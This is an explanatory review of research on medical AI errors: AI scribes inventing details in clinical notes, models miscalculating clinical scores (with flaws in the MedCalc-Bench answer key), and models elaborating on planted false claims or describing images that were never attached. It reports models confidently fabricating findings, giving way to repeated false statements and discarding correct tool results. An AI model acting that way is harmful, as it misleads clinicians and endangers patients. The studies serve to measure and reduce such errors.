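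Many of the errors added under the lenient instruction are matters of judgement, so the lenient figure doesn't mean that 97 per cent of the notes contained inventions. For text under the wrong heading, the share of candidates upheld rose from 4 per cent under the strict panel to 89 per cent under the lenient instruction. Inventions are easier to settle, because the only question is whether a fact appears in the transcript. Across the whole audit, the strict panel upheld 25 per cent of the candidates from the search for invented content, but only 6 per cent of those from the search for omissions.

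The strict figure of 31.3 per cent is not definitive either, because there is no answer key for these notes. The two clinicians accepted 13 of the rejected candidates, all of which the panel had rated important. This suggests the figure is low by the standards of practising doctors, though 13 cases are weak evidence. Every row of the table also omits errors that Opus 5 never proposed.

Vendors' own research has produced similar swings in error rates. *Beyond Literal Summarization*, which Fox and colleagues cite, reports that the share of content flagged in one set of notes fell from 35 to 9 per cent when reasonable clinical inferences counted as supported. An error rate is therefore little use to a hospital choosing a scribe unless the vendor also says what counted as an error and who decided.

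### Counting sentences and counting notes

Asgari and colleagues report a much smaller figure. Fifty doctors checked 12,999 sentences in notes that GPT-4 had mostly written from the same British mock consultations, and found 191 sentences, or 1.47 per cent, that the transcript didn't support. Two doctors checked each note, and a senior clinician settled disagreements.

Of the 191 sentences, 82 were fabrications, or 0.6 per cent of the total. People sometimes mistakenly quote the percentage for all 191 as the share of fabricated sentences. The others included 56 sentences that denied something clinically relevant and 20 that gave a cause nobody had stated. The doctors judged that 84 of the 191 could affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

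Most of the gap between 1.47 and 31.3 per cent arises because the first is a share of sentences and the second a share of whole notes. Error rates for single claims and whole chatbot replies differ mostly for the same reason. The notes in the sentence-level study averaged 29 sentences. If each sentence had a 1.47 per cent chance of containing an unsupported statement, independently of the others, about 35 per cent of notes would contain at least one. That is close to the audit's figure partly by luck, since the audit also counted omissions and used a different standard.

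The 1.47 per cent figure pools 18 experiments, including some with prompts that worked badly, so it isn't the rate for any one scribe either. One failed experiment produced 54 unsupported statements, more than a quarter of the total.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) covers 7,545 notes that 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis wrote with an AI scribe in July and August 2024. The physicians assessed 356 of the drafts, all from their own appointments. They reported made-up information in 11.5 per cent and omissions in 18 per cent. In 5.3 per cent they found some kind of error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. The serious errors included a false statement that the patient had diabetes and an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain when that wasn't part of the plan.

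These physicians knew things that aren't in any transcript, such as whether they had examined the patient. But they relied on memory, typically about four hours after the visit, and didn't check the drafts against a recording. They were also volunteers, and most assessed fewer than the 20 notes requested. Made-up information with a serious potential for harm appeared in 9 of the 356 drafts. If those 356 were typical, the pilot would have produced about 190 drafts with such errors in two months. According to the vendor's data, physicians changed a median of 9 per cent of the words and left 15 per cent of notes untouched, but these figures don't measure whether they removed the errors.

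### The reply that clinicians err too

Doctors' own notes are also far from perfect, so an error rate for AI scribes is weak evidence of whether they make records worse. Fox and colleagues didn't include notes by clinicians in their audit, so they couldn't compare the two.

Palm and colleagues compared an AI scribe's notes with physicians' notes for 97 real outpatient visits. For each visit, a specialist wrote a note using the same recording, transcript and background information as the scribe. Two reviewers, who didn't know which notes were the scribe's, found invented content in 31 per cent of the scribe's notes and 20 per cent of the physicians'.

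Physicians also wrote things that the reviewers considered invented, but the scribe did so more often. The difference between the two figures is more informative than either alone, because the same reviewers applied the same standard to both. The scribe's vendor also had no commercial reason to exaggerate the difference. The reviewers still found the scribe's notes more thorough and better organised, and preferred them overall by 47 to 39 per cent.

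The physicians, though, were working from recordings of patients they had never met, and there were only five of them, one per specialty. A doctor writing up her own appointment without a recording is more likely to forget or misremember what the patient said, but she knows whether she listened to the patient's chest. The study can't show whether she would make more or fewer errors overall.

Asgari and colleagues got a different result when members of their clinical team wrote notes from transcripts. The clinicians' notes had slightly more unsupported statements than GPT-4's and fewer omissions. This was one of the 18 experiments, and it was again run by a vendor with writers who hadn't seen the patients.

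The largest comparison measured the quality of notes rather than how often they contained invented entries. HealthDay (2026) reports that Reddy and colleagues gave five recorded primary care cases to 11 AI scribes and 18 human note-takers in the Veterans Health Administration, the health service for American veterans. Thirty raters, who didn't know where the notes came from, scored them out of 50. The human notes scored higher in all five cases, and the gap was widest for acute low back pain, at 43.8 against 20.3. The AI notes trailed most on thoroughness, whereas Palm and colleagues' reviewers preferred the AI notes on that measure.

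Both studies used versions of the same rating scale, which may not be reliable enough to settle the matter. Fox and colleagues report that in an earlier study, people rated 220 emergency department notes twice on this scale, and the two sets of scores were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.07). A note can also score well for being organised and thorough even if it describes an examination that never took place.

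On this evidence, the reply is a good argument against demanding perfect notes from a scribe, but it doesn't show that scribes invent less than doctors do. Palm and colleagues found that their scribe invented more, and the contrary result comes from one small experiment. All these studies compared unedited drafts with human notes, but in practice a doctor corrects the draft. The most important comparison is therefore between corrected drafts and notes doctors write themselves, and it depends on how many of the errors the doctor catches.

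### Remedies

The simplest remedy for invented names and sexes is to connect the scribe to the patient's record. Products such as Suki already do this, but its effect hasn't been measured. The audit's fall from 31.3 to 24.8 per cent is a recalculation, since no scribe in that study received a record. A record can supply facts that stay the same between visits, but not this morning's temperature. It could also introduce new mistakes if a scribe copied an old reading into today's note, or if the record disagreed with the patient. Fox and colleagues didn't test either possibility.

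Another approach is to tell the model to write "not mentioned" when it has no information, but such instructions are not enough by themselves. GPT-4 filled in the blanked-out passages even though Williams and colleagues had told it to add nothing. Tortus AI prompted the model to return "[NOT MENTIONED]", and it still made unsupported statements.

The researchers at Tortus AI also revised their prompts repeatedly. The table shows results for four versions, each tested on 25 consultations. "Major" errors are those that could affect diagnosis or treatment.

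| Experiment | Approach | Major unsupported statements | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Structured prompt | 4 | 24 | 114 |
| 8 | New template, fuller style rules, "unknown" allowed as a problem's status | 1 | 10 | 74 |
| 5 | Model lists the facts, then writes the note | 25 | 47 | 188 |
| 11 | Fixed form with revised instructions | 2 | 0 | 54 |

Asgari and colleagues credit the improvement from experiment 3 to experiment 8 partly to the "unknown" option. But both prompts allowed "[NOT MENTIONED]", and the template and style rules changed at the same time, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of permitting a blank. The fall from four major unsupported statements to one could also be due to chance. The reduction in omissions is more convincing because the numbers are larger, although the team refined its prompts on the same consultations it used to compare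 them.

The prompt in experiment 8 also tells the model to "Always document if drug allergies are present or not". If nobody asked about allergies, the model can't follow this instruction truthfully, and "no known allergies" may look like the most natural way to comply. A safer wording would ask for one of three entries: allergies reported, allergies denied, or not discussed. Nobody appears to have tested whether that reduces invented entries.

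Listing the facts before writing the note made every kind of error more common, so even a plausible change to a prompt needs a test. The result comes from a June 2023 version of GPT-4, and a current model might respond differently.

A scribe could also link each statement in the note to the part of the transcript that supports it. No published trial seems to have tested whether such links help doctors find invented entries. Asgari and colleagues built software for their reviewers that highlighted the transcript sentences closest to each part of a note, but they didn't compare reviews with and without the highlighting.

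Automatic checks give some indirect support. In a companion paper to the audit, Fox and colleagues had language models compare notes with transcripts. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.79 and 0.94 at telling notes with added or altered content from clean ones, but between 0.50 and 0.63 for notes with something missing. Links would have the same weakness, because a note that omits an allergy has no statement about it to link.

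Links should work best for inventions with no basis in the conversation. No line of the transcript could support "Gemzar" as a patient's name, so the missing link would warn the doctor. The thumb splint is harder to catch because a link would lead to the moment when the clinician proposed it, and the doctor would have to read on to find the correction. For the home temperature, a link would show that the patient said 37, not 13.7, but the doctor would still have to notice that nobody in the clinic had measured it.

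## Wrong clinical scores

A model can record every measurement correctly in a clinical note and still get a score wrong, because it has to calculate the score from those measurements. A clinical score is a number computed from patient data or a questionnaire by a fixed rule and used to guide care. Some rules add up points, such as the HEART score for chest pain, which gives one point to a patient aged 45 to 64 and two to an older one, then adds points for other findings. Others are equations, such as those that estimate kidney function from a blood test, age and sex.

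### From the record to the score

To produce a score, a model chooses the rule, extracts the inputs from the record, converts their units if necessary, applies the rule and interprets the result. *From Scores to Steps* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) sorts the mistakes models make in these steps into eight classes. The counts below are for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, which reasoned step by step through 940 cases. One answer could contain several errors.

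| Step | Error class | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the rule | Wrong or distorted formula | Multiplying by 0.016 instead of 0.024 | 757 |
| Extract the inputs | Wrong value | Using yesterday's blood test | 301 |
| Extract the inputs | Missing value | Calculating without the patient's weight | 308 |
| Extract the inputs | Misjudged finding | Treating a trace of fluid in the abdomen as none | 305 |
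| Convert the units | Unit error | Using 134 µmol/L as 134 mg/dL | 204 |
| Apply the rule | Missing adjustment | Leaving out the factor for women | 148 |
| Apply the rule | Arithmetic error | Adding 1, 2 and 1 to get 5 | 426 |
| Apply the rule | Rounding error | Rounding too early | 11 |

These counts are approximate because a language model assigned the classes, and in a check on 46 cases its labels matched those of medical experts less often than non-expert human reviewers' labels did. Llama 3.1 8B is also far weaker than a frontier model, which would reproduce more of the formulas correctly.

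Larger models still choose the wrong inputs. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026) describes a man whose creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys clear, was 1.0 mg/dL at an outpatient visit and 2.0 six days later in the emergency department. Asked about his first admission, GLM-4.7, a mid-range model from the Chinese company Zhipu, counted the outpatient visit as an admission and used 1.0. This doubled his estimated kidney function, which doctors use to set drug doses, from about 30 to 61 millilitres a minute. The higher figure would not look odd to someone who hadn't read the record.

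None of the eight classes covers the last step, interpreting the score, because the test ends once the model has produced a number. A model could calculate a score correctly, apply the cut-off from a different version of that score, and still be marked right.

### A liver score in the wrong units

The Model for End-Stage Liver Disease, or MELD, estimates how likely a patient with severe liver disease is to die within three months without a transplant. The original version is

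$$\mathrm{MELD} = 3.78\ln(\text{bilirubin}) + 11.2\ln(\text{INR}) + 9.57\ln(\text{creatinine}) + 6.43$$

Bilirubin is a pigment that the liver removes from the blood, and the INR measures how slowly the blood clots. Bilirubin and creatinine must be in mg/dL. The rule sets any input below 1 to 1 and any creatinine above 4 to 4, then rounds the result to a whole number.

A hypothetical patient has a bilirubin of 3 mg/dL, an INR of 1.8 and a creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL. Her score is 4.15 + 6.58 + 3.88 + 6.43 = 21.04, or 21. Many laboratories outside the United States would report the same creatinine as 133 µmol/L. If a model reads that as 133 mg/dL and applies the cap, the creatinine term rises from 3.88 to 13.27 and the score becomes 30.

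| What the model does with creatinine | Value in the formula | Creatinine term | MELD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses 1.5 mg/dL correctly | 1.5 | 3.88 | 21 |
| Reads 133 µmol/L as mg/dL and applies the cap | 4 | 13.27 | 30 |
| Reads 133 µmol/L as mg/dL and forgets the cap | 133 | 46.80 | 64 |
| Takes 1.5 mg/dL for µmol/L and converts it | 1 (raised from 0.017) | 0 | 17 |

A model that makes only the unit error gets 30, which looks plausible. One that also omits the cap gets 64, which is above the scale's maximum of 40 and would probably prompt a doctor to check it. The cap is meant to keep very high creatinine from dominating the score, but here it also hides the unit error.

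In the United States and other countries that allocate livers by MELD, a higher score generally means higher priority, although blood group, distance and special exceptions also matter. A score of 30 would move this patient ahead of otherwise similar candidates who scored between 22 and 29 and are sicker than she is by this measure, while a score of 17 would put her behind people who are less ill. A transplant registry normally calculates the official score from results that hospitals submit, so a chatbot's answer wouldn't directly change her place on the list. It could still affect whether a doctor refers her for a transplant. If a hospital submitted the creatinine in the wrong unit, that could also change the official score.

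Newer versions of the score exist. MELD-Na adds blood sodium, and MELD 3.0 also adds albumin (a blood protein) and sex, and changes some of the limits. The same unit error would therefore change the score by a different amount depending on the version, and a model must also use the version the doctor wants.

### How MedCalc-Bench marks an answer

Most of the published error rates come from *MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built from 55 calculators listed as popular on the medical website MDCalc. Nineteen add up points and 36 use equations. Each of the 1,047 cases combines a patient note with a question that names the score to calculate. The notes come mostly from published case reports and exam questions, but the researchers wrote their own for 21 of the calculators because they found no suitable ones.

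Points scores and dates must match the answer key exactly, while answers to other equations must be within 5 per cent of it. GPT-4, the best model in the original tests, got 20.8 per cent of the cases right when it had to answer immediately. It got 37.9 per cent when it reasoned step by step and 50.9 per cent when it also saw a worked example for the same calculator.

In the audit, Krohn-Grimberghe quotes 34.8 per cent as the best result for direct prompting, in which the model receives the note and the question but no formula. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, achieved it on a Stanford University leaderboard using MedCalc-Bench Verified, a corrected version of the benchmark.

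The 5 per cent tolerance can let a wrong formula pass. In one case that Wang and colleagues describe, a man had a blood sodium of 127 and a very high blood sugar of 527 mg/dL, which lowers the measured sodium. The question asked for the corrected value by a named equation:

$$127 + 0.024 \times (527 - 100) = 137.2$$

The model calculated 127 + 0.016 × 527 = 135.4. It used the wrong coefficient and did not subtract 100 from 527. The benchmark accepts anything between 130.4 and 144.1, so it marked the answer correct. Those values run from clearly low sodium to the upper part of the normal range.

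Wang and colleagues therefore graded the formula, the inputs, the arithmetic and the final answer separately, and counted a case as correct only if all four were right. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.7 to 43.6 per cent. Some of that fall could reflect stricter rounding rather than faulty reasoning. The paper describes a tolerance as tight as 0.005, but its printed instructions for the grading model allow reasonable rounding, so it is unclear how strict the marking was.

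### Errors in the answer key

Krohn-Grimberghe checked the code for all 55 calculators against original publications, clinical guidelines and MDCalc, using language models for part of the review. The audit reports more than 20 errors, although its summary table adds up to 20. Several of the errors had put wrong answers into the answer key.

The program for the Charlson Comorbidity Index, which predicts survival from a patient's other illnesses, looked up liver disease under a misspelt name, so every patient with liver disease got no points for it. Another program, which converts opioid doses to an equivalent dose of morphine, multiplied fentanyl patch doses by 0.13 instead of 2.4. The result was about one-eighteenth of the correct figure, and a doctor relying on it could badly underestimate how much opioid a patient was taking.

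Not every item on the list is a plain mistake. The audit counts replacing MELD-Na with MELD 3.0 as a correction, but a hospital could have had good reason to use either version at different times. After the change, a model that calculated MELD-Na correctly could be marked wrong.

Wang and colleagues had already found similar problems. With two clinicians, they removed 108 of 1,048 records, including every case for four calculators. The answer key for the Caprini score, which estimates the risk of blood clots, gave all women an extra point meant only for pregnancy and certain other obstetric conditions. For another calculator, the question specified an answer in seconds, but the answer key was in milliseconds.

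If about a tenth of the answer key is faulty, a model that calculates every clinical score correctly will still get well below 100 per cent. Results from the original, cleaned and verified versions aren't directly comparable, because correcting the key can raise a model's score.

### Giving the model the formula

Doctors normally look up long scoring rules or use a calculator rather than memorise them. Krohn-Grimberghe argues that a test without the formula mostly measures memory and arithmetic, and reran the benchmark with each calculator's formula, scoring rules and units in the prompt.

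| Model | Cases | No formula | With formula | With formula and extra guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V | 1,100 | 51.9% | 81.5% | 82.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 275 | 36.0% | 85.5% | 84.0% |

The extra guidance covered how to list the patient's visits and choose the right one. It made little difference overall, though it corrected the creatinine error described earlier. GLM-4.6V may have run some calculations in Python even without the formula, which would explain why it started so far ahead of its successor.

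The gain of 30 to 50 percentage points is too large to be due to chance, but it probably overstates how much the models failed to recall. The formulas came from the benchmark's own code, so they also specified which version of a score the answer key used and sometimes how it rounded results. A model working without them would have been marked wrong for using another legitimate version, even if it recalled that version correctly.

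Krohn-Grimberghe then gave GPT-5.2 the 198 cases that GLM-4.6V had got wrong even with the formula and the guidance. GPT-5.2 could also search the web and use tools, and it solved 140 of them. Of the other 58, the audit attributed 29 to errors by GPT-5.2 and 19 to the answer key or the marking, and left 10 undecided. Adding the 140 to the 902 cases that GLM-4.6V had solved brings the total to 94.7 per cent, or 97.4 per cent if the 19 and the 10 are also counted as correct. Neither figure is a measured score for GPT-5.2, because nobody checked whether it could also solve those 902.

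### Results for newer models

In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) tested 61 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on medical tasks. The average score on MedCalc-Bench without tools was about 44 per cent. Many of the models were small, so this average is a poor guide to how the strongest performed.

Newer models with access to Python do much better, by their developers' figures. Krohn-Grimberghe quotes Anthropic's result of 61.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) quotes the company's figure of 86.24 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the latest verified version of the benchmark. The two tests may have used different answer keys, so part of the 25-point difference could come from corrections to the key. Nobody seems to have published MedCalc-Bench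 results for the strongest models of autumn 2026.

Zhong and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 write a program for each of the 55 calculators without looking up the rules, then gave the programs the correct inputs. The results matched the answer key in 74 per cent of cases. When GPT-5.5 could look up the rules and repair its programs after trying them on sample cases, the figure rose to 95 per cent. Those samples came from the benchmark's training set, so the repairs could also have fitted the programs to the benchmark's formats and rounding.

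The task is easier when the question names the score. A doctor may instead ask about a patient's risk of stroke and bleeding before prescribing an anticoagulant, and the model must then identify the two scores needed, CHA₂DS₂-VASc and HAS-BLED. Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *MedCalc-Pro*, built a test with 1,158 cases of this kind. Their best system, which ran on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and had programs for 77 calculators, got 80 per cent of scores right when the question named a single calculator and 60 per cent when it had to choose several itself.

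Accuracy also fell as calculators required more inputs, each of which gives the model another chance to misread the record. Scores were right 69 per cent of the time for calculators with up to three inputs, 54 per cent for those with four to seven and 43 per cent for those with more.

### Leaving the calculation to a program

A calculator program applies the same rule every time and makes no arithmetic mistakes. GLM-4.7, working without tools, calculated 0.9938 to the power of 53 as 0.7246, but the correct answer, which any ordinary calculator would give, is 0.7192. A model that uses a calculator program still has to choose which one to use and supply the inputs.

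Wang and colleagues tested the effect of giving the model the formula, having it write Python code for the calculation, and doing both. These are the error counts for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Error class | Neither | Formula only | Code only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or distorted formula | 757 | 211 | 776 | 170 |
| Arithmetic error | 426 | 318 | 91 | 74 |
| Wrong value | 301 | 213 | 416 | 237 |
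| Missing value | 308 | 142 | 430 | 131 |
| Misjudged finding | 305 | 238 | 318 | 223 |

Supplying the formula removed most of the formula errors, and using code removed most of the arithmetic errors. Code alone did not reduce formula errors, because a wrong formula gives a wrong score even when the arithmetic is correct. Even with both the formula and code, wrong values fell by only 21 per cent and misjudged findings by 27 per cent.

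The stronger GPT-4o gained less. Its accuracy on equations rose from 54 per cent with a worked example to 64 per cent with the formula and code, but its accuracy on points scores fell from 62 to 51 per cent. The worked examples showed how to turn a patient's history into points, which the list of rules did not.

In Wang and colleagues' method, the model writes new code for every patient and can make a new mistake each time. Zhong and colleagues instead had GPT-5.5 write each program once. A much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then read each patient's note and filled in a fixed form with the inputs, and the stored program calculated the answer. This system got 86.7 per cent of the 1,100 verified cases right, compared with 69.5 per cent when Qwen3-8B did the calculation itself.

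A calculator program can't correct wrong inputs, and at least one input was wrong in 80 of the system's remaining 146 errors. One patient with chest pain had diabetes and high blood pressure and was taking atorvastatin, a drug for high cholesterol. Qwen3-8B recorded the diabetes and high blood pressure but not the high cholesterol, because the note never stated it outright. Two risk factors earn one point on the HEART score and three earn two, so the program returned 4 instead of 5.

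The key matched 97.5 per cent of the individual inputs. A calculator in this test needs about six inputs on average, so if errors were independent, about 14 per cent of cases would contain at least one. Input errors caused wrong answers in only 7 per cent of cases, probably because the errors cluster in difficult notes and some don't change the score.

The other 66 errors arose after the model had extracted every input correctly. One program was meant to convert a dose of hydrocortisone, a steroid, into dexamethasone, a stronger one. It checked the drug's name for "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone", so it used the conversion for cortisone and returned 4.89 mg instead of 6.03 mg. A program removes formula errors only if its own code is right. MedCalc-Bench's calculators contained similar mistakes, such as the misspelt liver disease. An error in a shared program affects every patient it applies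 to, but one correction fixes it for all of them, whereas a model working from memory can make a different error each time.

Models don't always use a calculator well when they are given one. Warner and colleagues gave some of the models they tested a calculator and a Python tool, and the results ranged from large gains to large losses. They then examined the cases that went wrong only when the model had the tools. GPT-5.1 had 54 such cases, and in 24 of them it never called a tool. Some of those may be due to chance. Gemini 3 Pro Preview received the correct result from a tool 13 times and then gave a different answer. Software can prevent this by copying the tool's result into the record instead of asking the model to repeat it.

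Some input errors are easy to catch before the calculation. *LabFactory* (2026) describes a system with 55 coded calculators that checks whether units and values are plausible and sends doubtful ones back to the model to recheck. This check should stop a creatinine of 133 mg/dL if it runs before the MELD cap reduces 133 to 4. It would not stop the outpatient creatinine of 1.0, because that value is plausible even though it comes from the wrong day.

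Zhao and colleagues measured the effect of checking inputs for completeness, type and units, and then comparing them with the record. In 62 cases where one score depended on another, the final score was right 76 per cent of the time with these checks and 65 per cent without them. The difference is about seven cases, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

It is harder to assess how models handle missing inputs, because these tests mostly use notes that contain everything the calculation needs. A program can refuse to calculate MELD without an INR. Scores that add up points are riskier, because a system can treat an unmentioned risk factor as absent. Zhong and colleagues told their model to do this with yes-or-no items, which suits the benchmark but would give a patient a lower score just because nobody asked about a risk factor. For the patient with chest pain, a more cautious program could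 report a score of 4 or 5, depending on his cholesterol.

A program also can't verify that its inputs are genuine. If a model invented a patient's PHQ-9 answers, the PHQ-9 calculator in Zhao and colleagues' system would add them up correctly.

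## Answers built on false or missing input

Language models often process false input as readily as true input. If a flight has moved to gate B41 and the traveller asks how long the walk to B22 takes, an assistant may simply estimate the walk to B22. Researchers have tested this by planting invented diseases and false advice in medical text, and by asking models about images that nobody attached.

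### Why a model accepts a false premise

A false statement in the context influences a model's next words just as a true one would. In medical writing, named diseases are nearly always real, and questions about them normally lead to a description or advice. So the most likely reply to a question about an invented disease reads like a reply about a real one. To reject the premise, the model would have to recognise that it has learned nothing about the disease. It lacks this same ability when it guesses a stranger's birthday.

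Models can also accept a false statement after a user repeats it. Financial Express describes a 2026 study in which researchers at the University of Arizona repeated 100 false statements, such as that a square has five sides, up to 50 times in one conversation. GPT-3.5 rejected 96 of them at first but eventually accepted 18. Across seven models, all now old, the share of false statements affirmed ranged from 0.08 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 12.3 per cent for GPT-3.5. The models were more likely to affirm false claims on subjects with little information online. A model's training text repeatedly contradicts the claim that a square has five sides but contains nothing about an invented disease.

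For missing images, *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) offers a more formal explanation. Developers usually build a model that reads images on top of a language model that already knows a great deal, then train it on images paired with questions and answers. The language model can often predict the answer from the question alone. Let $\theta_{\text{text}}$ be the best model that ignores images completely. If

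$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_{\text{text}}) \le \min_{\theta}\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \varepsilon$$

for some small $\varepsilon$, its training loss is almost as low as that of the best model of any kind, so training gives little reason to look at the image. More data of the same sort wouldn't help, because the training data never include a question whose image is missing.

The paper then supposes that a model without an image averages over the images that usually accompany such a question:

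$$\hat{p}(a \mid q) = \sum_{v} p(a \mid q, v)\,\hat{p}(v \mid q)$$

Here $q$ is the question, $a$ the answer and $v$ a possible image. People tend to publish images that show something noteworthy, so the imagined chest X-ray is more likely to show disease than a typical real one. This explanation is a hypothesis about training, and nobody has yet traced the process inside a frontier model.

### Invented details in patient cases

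In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable to adversarial hallucination attacks*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) tested six models on 300 fictional patient cases that physicians had validated. Each case contained one invented laboratory test, physical sign or disease. The researchers measured how often a model elaborated on the invention instead of questioning it.

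The models did so in 66 per cent of replies on average, with individual models ranging from 50 to 82 per cent. When the researchers added a short caution that the information might be inaccurate, the average fell to 44 per cent, and GPT-4o's rate fell from 53 to 23 per cent. In Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, Eyal Klang, one of the senior authors, says that the reminder cut the errors "nearly in half". GPT-4o's rate fell by more than half, but the average fell by only a third.

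Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks each token, made no significant difference. A lower temperature favors the most probable tokens, but that won't avoid the error if the most probable reply accepts the premise.

Every case contained an invented detail, so a model that questioned every unusual term would have scored perfectly. The experiment therefore can't show whether the caution also makes models doubt real but rare diseases.

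A newer model isn't necessarily better at this. The software vendor Respan reports that in a 2026 follow-up using the same method, when the prompt included no warning, GPT-5 elaborated on the invented detail in 65 per cent of cases and GPT-4o in 53 per cent. This is a second-hand account from a company with a product to sell, so it deserves less weight than the original study.

### False advice in hospital notes

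In February 2026, Omar and many of the same colleagues published a larger study in *The Lancet Digital Health*. HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation* reports that the researchers tested 20 models with more than 3.4 million prompts, all containing false health claims. Mount Sinai's announcement mentions nine models and more than a million prompts. The claims came from real hospital discharge summaries into which the researchers had inserted one false recommendation, from health myths on social media, and from 300 physician-validated scenarios.

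The researchers presented each prompt once in neutral wording and ten times with a named logical fallacy, such as circular reasoning or hasty generalisation. They recorded whether the model accepted the claim and whether it pointed out the fallacy. The total of 3.4 million prompts comes from only about 15,000 different prompts, each given to 20 models in 11 wordings.

Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a discharge note that told patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk to soothe the symptoms. Several models accepted this as ordinary medical advice. Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* reports that models were more likely to accept false claims written in doctors' language than claims from social media. Klang concludes that a claim's wording influences these models more than its correctness.

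The comparison between hospital notes and social media doesn't fully support that conclusion. Popular myths have often been debunked online, so a model may have learned that they are false, but nobody had debunked the recommendations that the researchers had just invented. The ten fallacy versions are better evidence because they present the same claim in different wording. According to *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, most of the fallacies made models less likely to accept a claim, but appeals to authority and slippery-slope arguments made them more likely to. One possible reason is that bad arguments often accompany false claims in the training text, while correct medical advice often cites an authority.

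Larger models tended to accept fewer false claims, with exceptions. According to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's commentary on the study, GPT-4o was the least susceptible, and models trained for medicine did worse than general ones. A hospital therefore can't assume that a medical model will be less likely to accept false claims in a faulty note.

### Images that nobody attached

*Mirage*, a Stanford University study by Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), tested models with 200 questions about images that were never attached. The questions covered 20 categories, including chest X-rays, number plates and paintings. The researchers call a reply a mirage if it describes the absent image without expressing doubt or mentioning that the image is missing. The frontier models they tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60 per cent of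 the time on average.

GPT-5 wrote a structured report on a non-existent chest X-ray and concluded there was no acute abnormality. Gemini 3 Pro diagnosed a stroke from a brain scan it never received. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

GPT-5 also judged the replies. It checked only whether a reply mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty, and the researchers counted every other reply as a mirage. That would include replies that confidently gave general information without describing an image, so the true rate could be somewhat lower.

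Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of image, 200 times each, without attaching any images. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases combined were more common than either. They included heart attacks and skin cancer, which need urgent attention. This bias fits the theory that models make up noteworthy images. But every prompt stated that an image was attached, so the results show what Gemini invents when misled, not how often it would invent a diagnosis without that statement.

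An alarming description of a missing image might at least lead a doctor to look at the real one. GPT-5's report of a normal chest X-ray could do more harm if it reassured someone whose scan had failed to upload.

### What mirages mean for image tests

Asadi and colleagues also ran six standard image and video tests without the images or videos. They calculated a "mirage score" by dividing a model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them. The four models averaged between 70 and 80 per cent, meaning they kept most of their accuracy without the images or videos.

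Some of this is luck. On VQA-RAD, a set of yes-or-no questions about medical scans, flipping a coin gives the right answer half the time. If a model scored 75 per cent with the scans, coin-flipping alone would give it a mirage score of 67 per cent.

But luck can't explain everything. The researchers trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large test on chest X-rays, with the images removed. On questions it hadn't seen, it beat every frontier model tested and scored over 10 per cent higher than radiologists on average. The model can't read X-rays, so the questions must contain patterns that give away many of the answers.

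To remove such questions, the researchers discarded any that at least one of three models had answered correctly without images. They then retested the models on the rest, with images. The table covers microscopy (MicroVQA), expert medicine (MedXpertQA-MM) and academic subjects (MMMU-Pro). Its first column of results is calculated from the published counts.

| Test | Model | Correct without images | Correct with images | With images, remaining questions only |
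|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 44% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 63.5% | 22.1% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 32% | 68.8% | 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 44% | 65.5% | 41.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49% | 65.9% | 39.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 77.8% | 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 48% | 76.0% | 67.1% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 68.0% | 68.2% |
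| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 45% | 81.0% | 72.8% |

The large fall in scores on MicroVQA exaggerates how little the models used the images. The cleaning removed 77 per cent of the questions, but if three models had guessed blindly among five options, luck alone would have removed about 49 per cent. All three models got the remaining questions wrong without images, so any of them that gave the same answers with images would now score zero. Asadi and colleagues say the new scores are useful only for comparing the models involved.

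They also claim that, for every model and test, accuracy without images was greater than the accuracy that images added. The counts from the cleaning don't support this for Gemini 3 Pro. On MicroVQA it got 32 per cent right without images, and images added 37 points. The figures may come from separate runs, but they show that the strongest of these models gained a lot from the images.

To find questions that don't need the image, some test designers already tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. This check may miss many such questions, because GPT-5.1 usually did worse under that instruction than when it received the same question without being told the image was missing.

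### How severe the errors are

A planted-error test can count a made-up reference and a made-up treatment as the same kind of failure. Allaf and Ozcan (2026) tried to separate the two in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*. They asked five models 100 questions about orthodontics, 45 of which included something that doesn't exist, such as a bracket system, a skull measurement or a paper attributed to a real author. Nobody can correctly describe something that doesn't exist, so the researchers didn't need experts to agree on the right answers to those questions.

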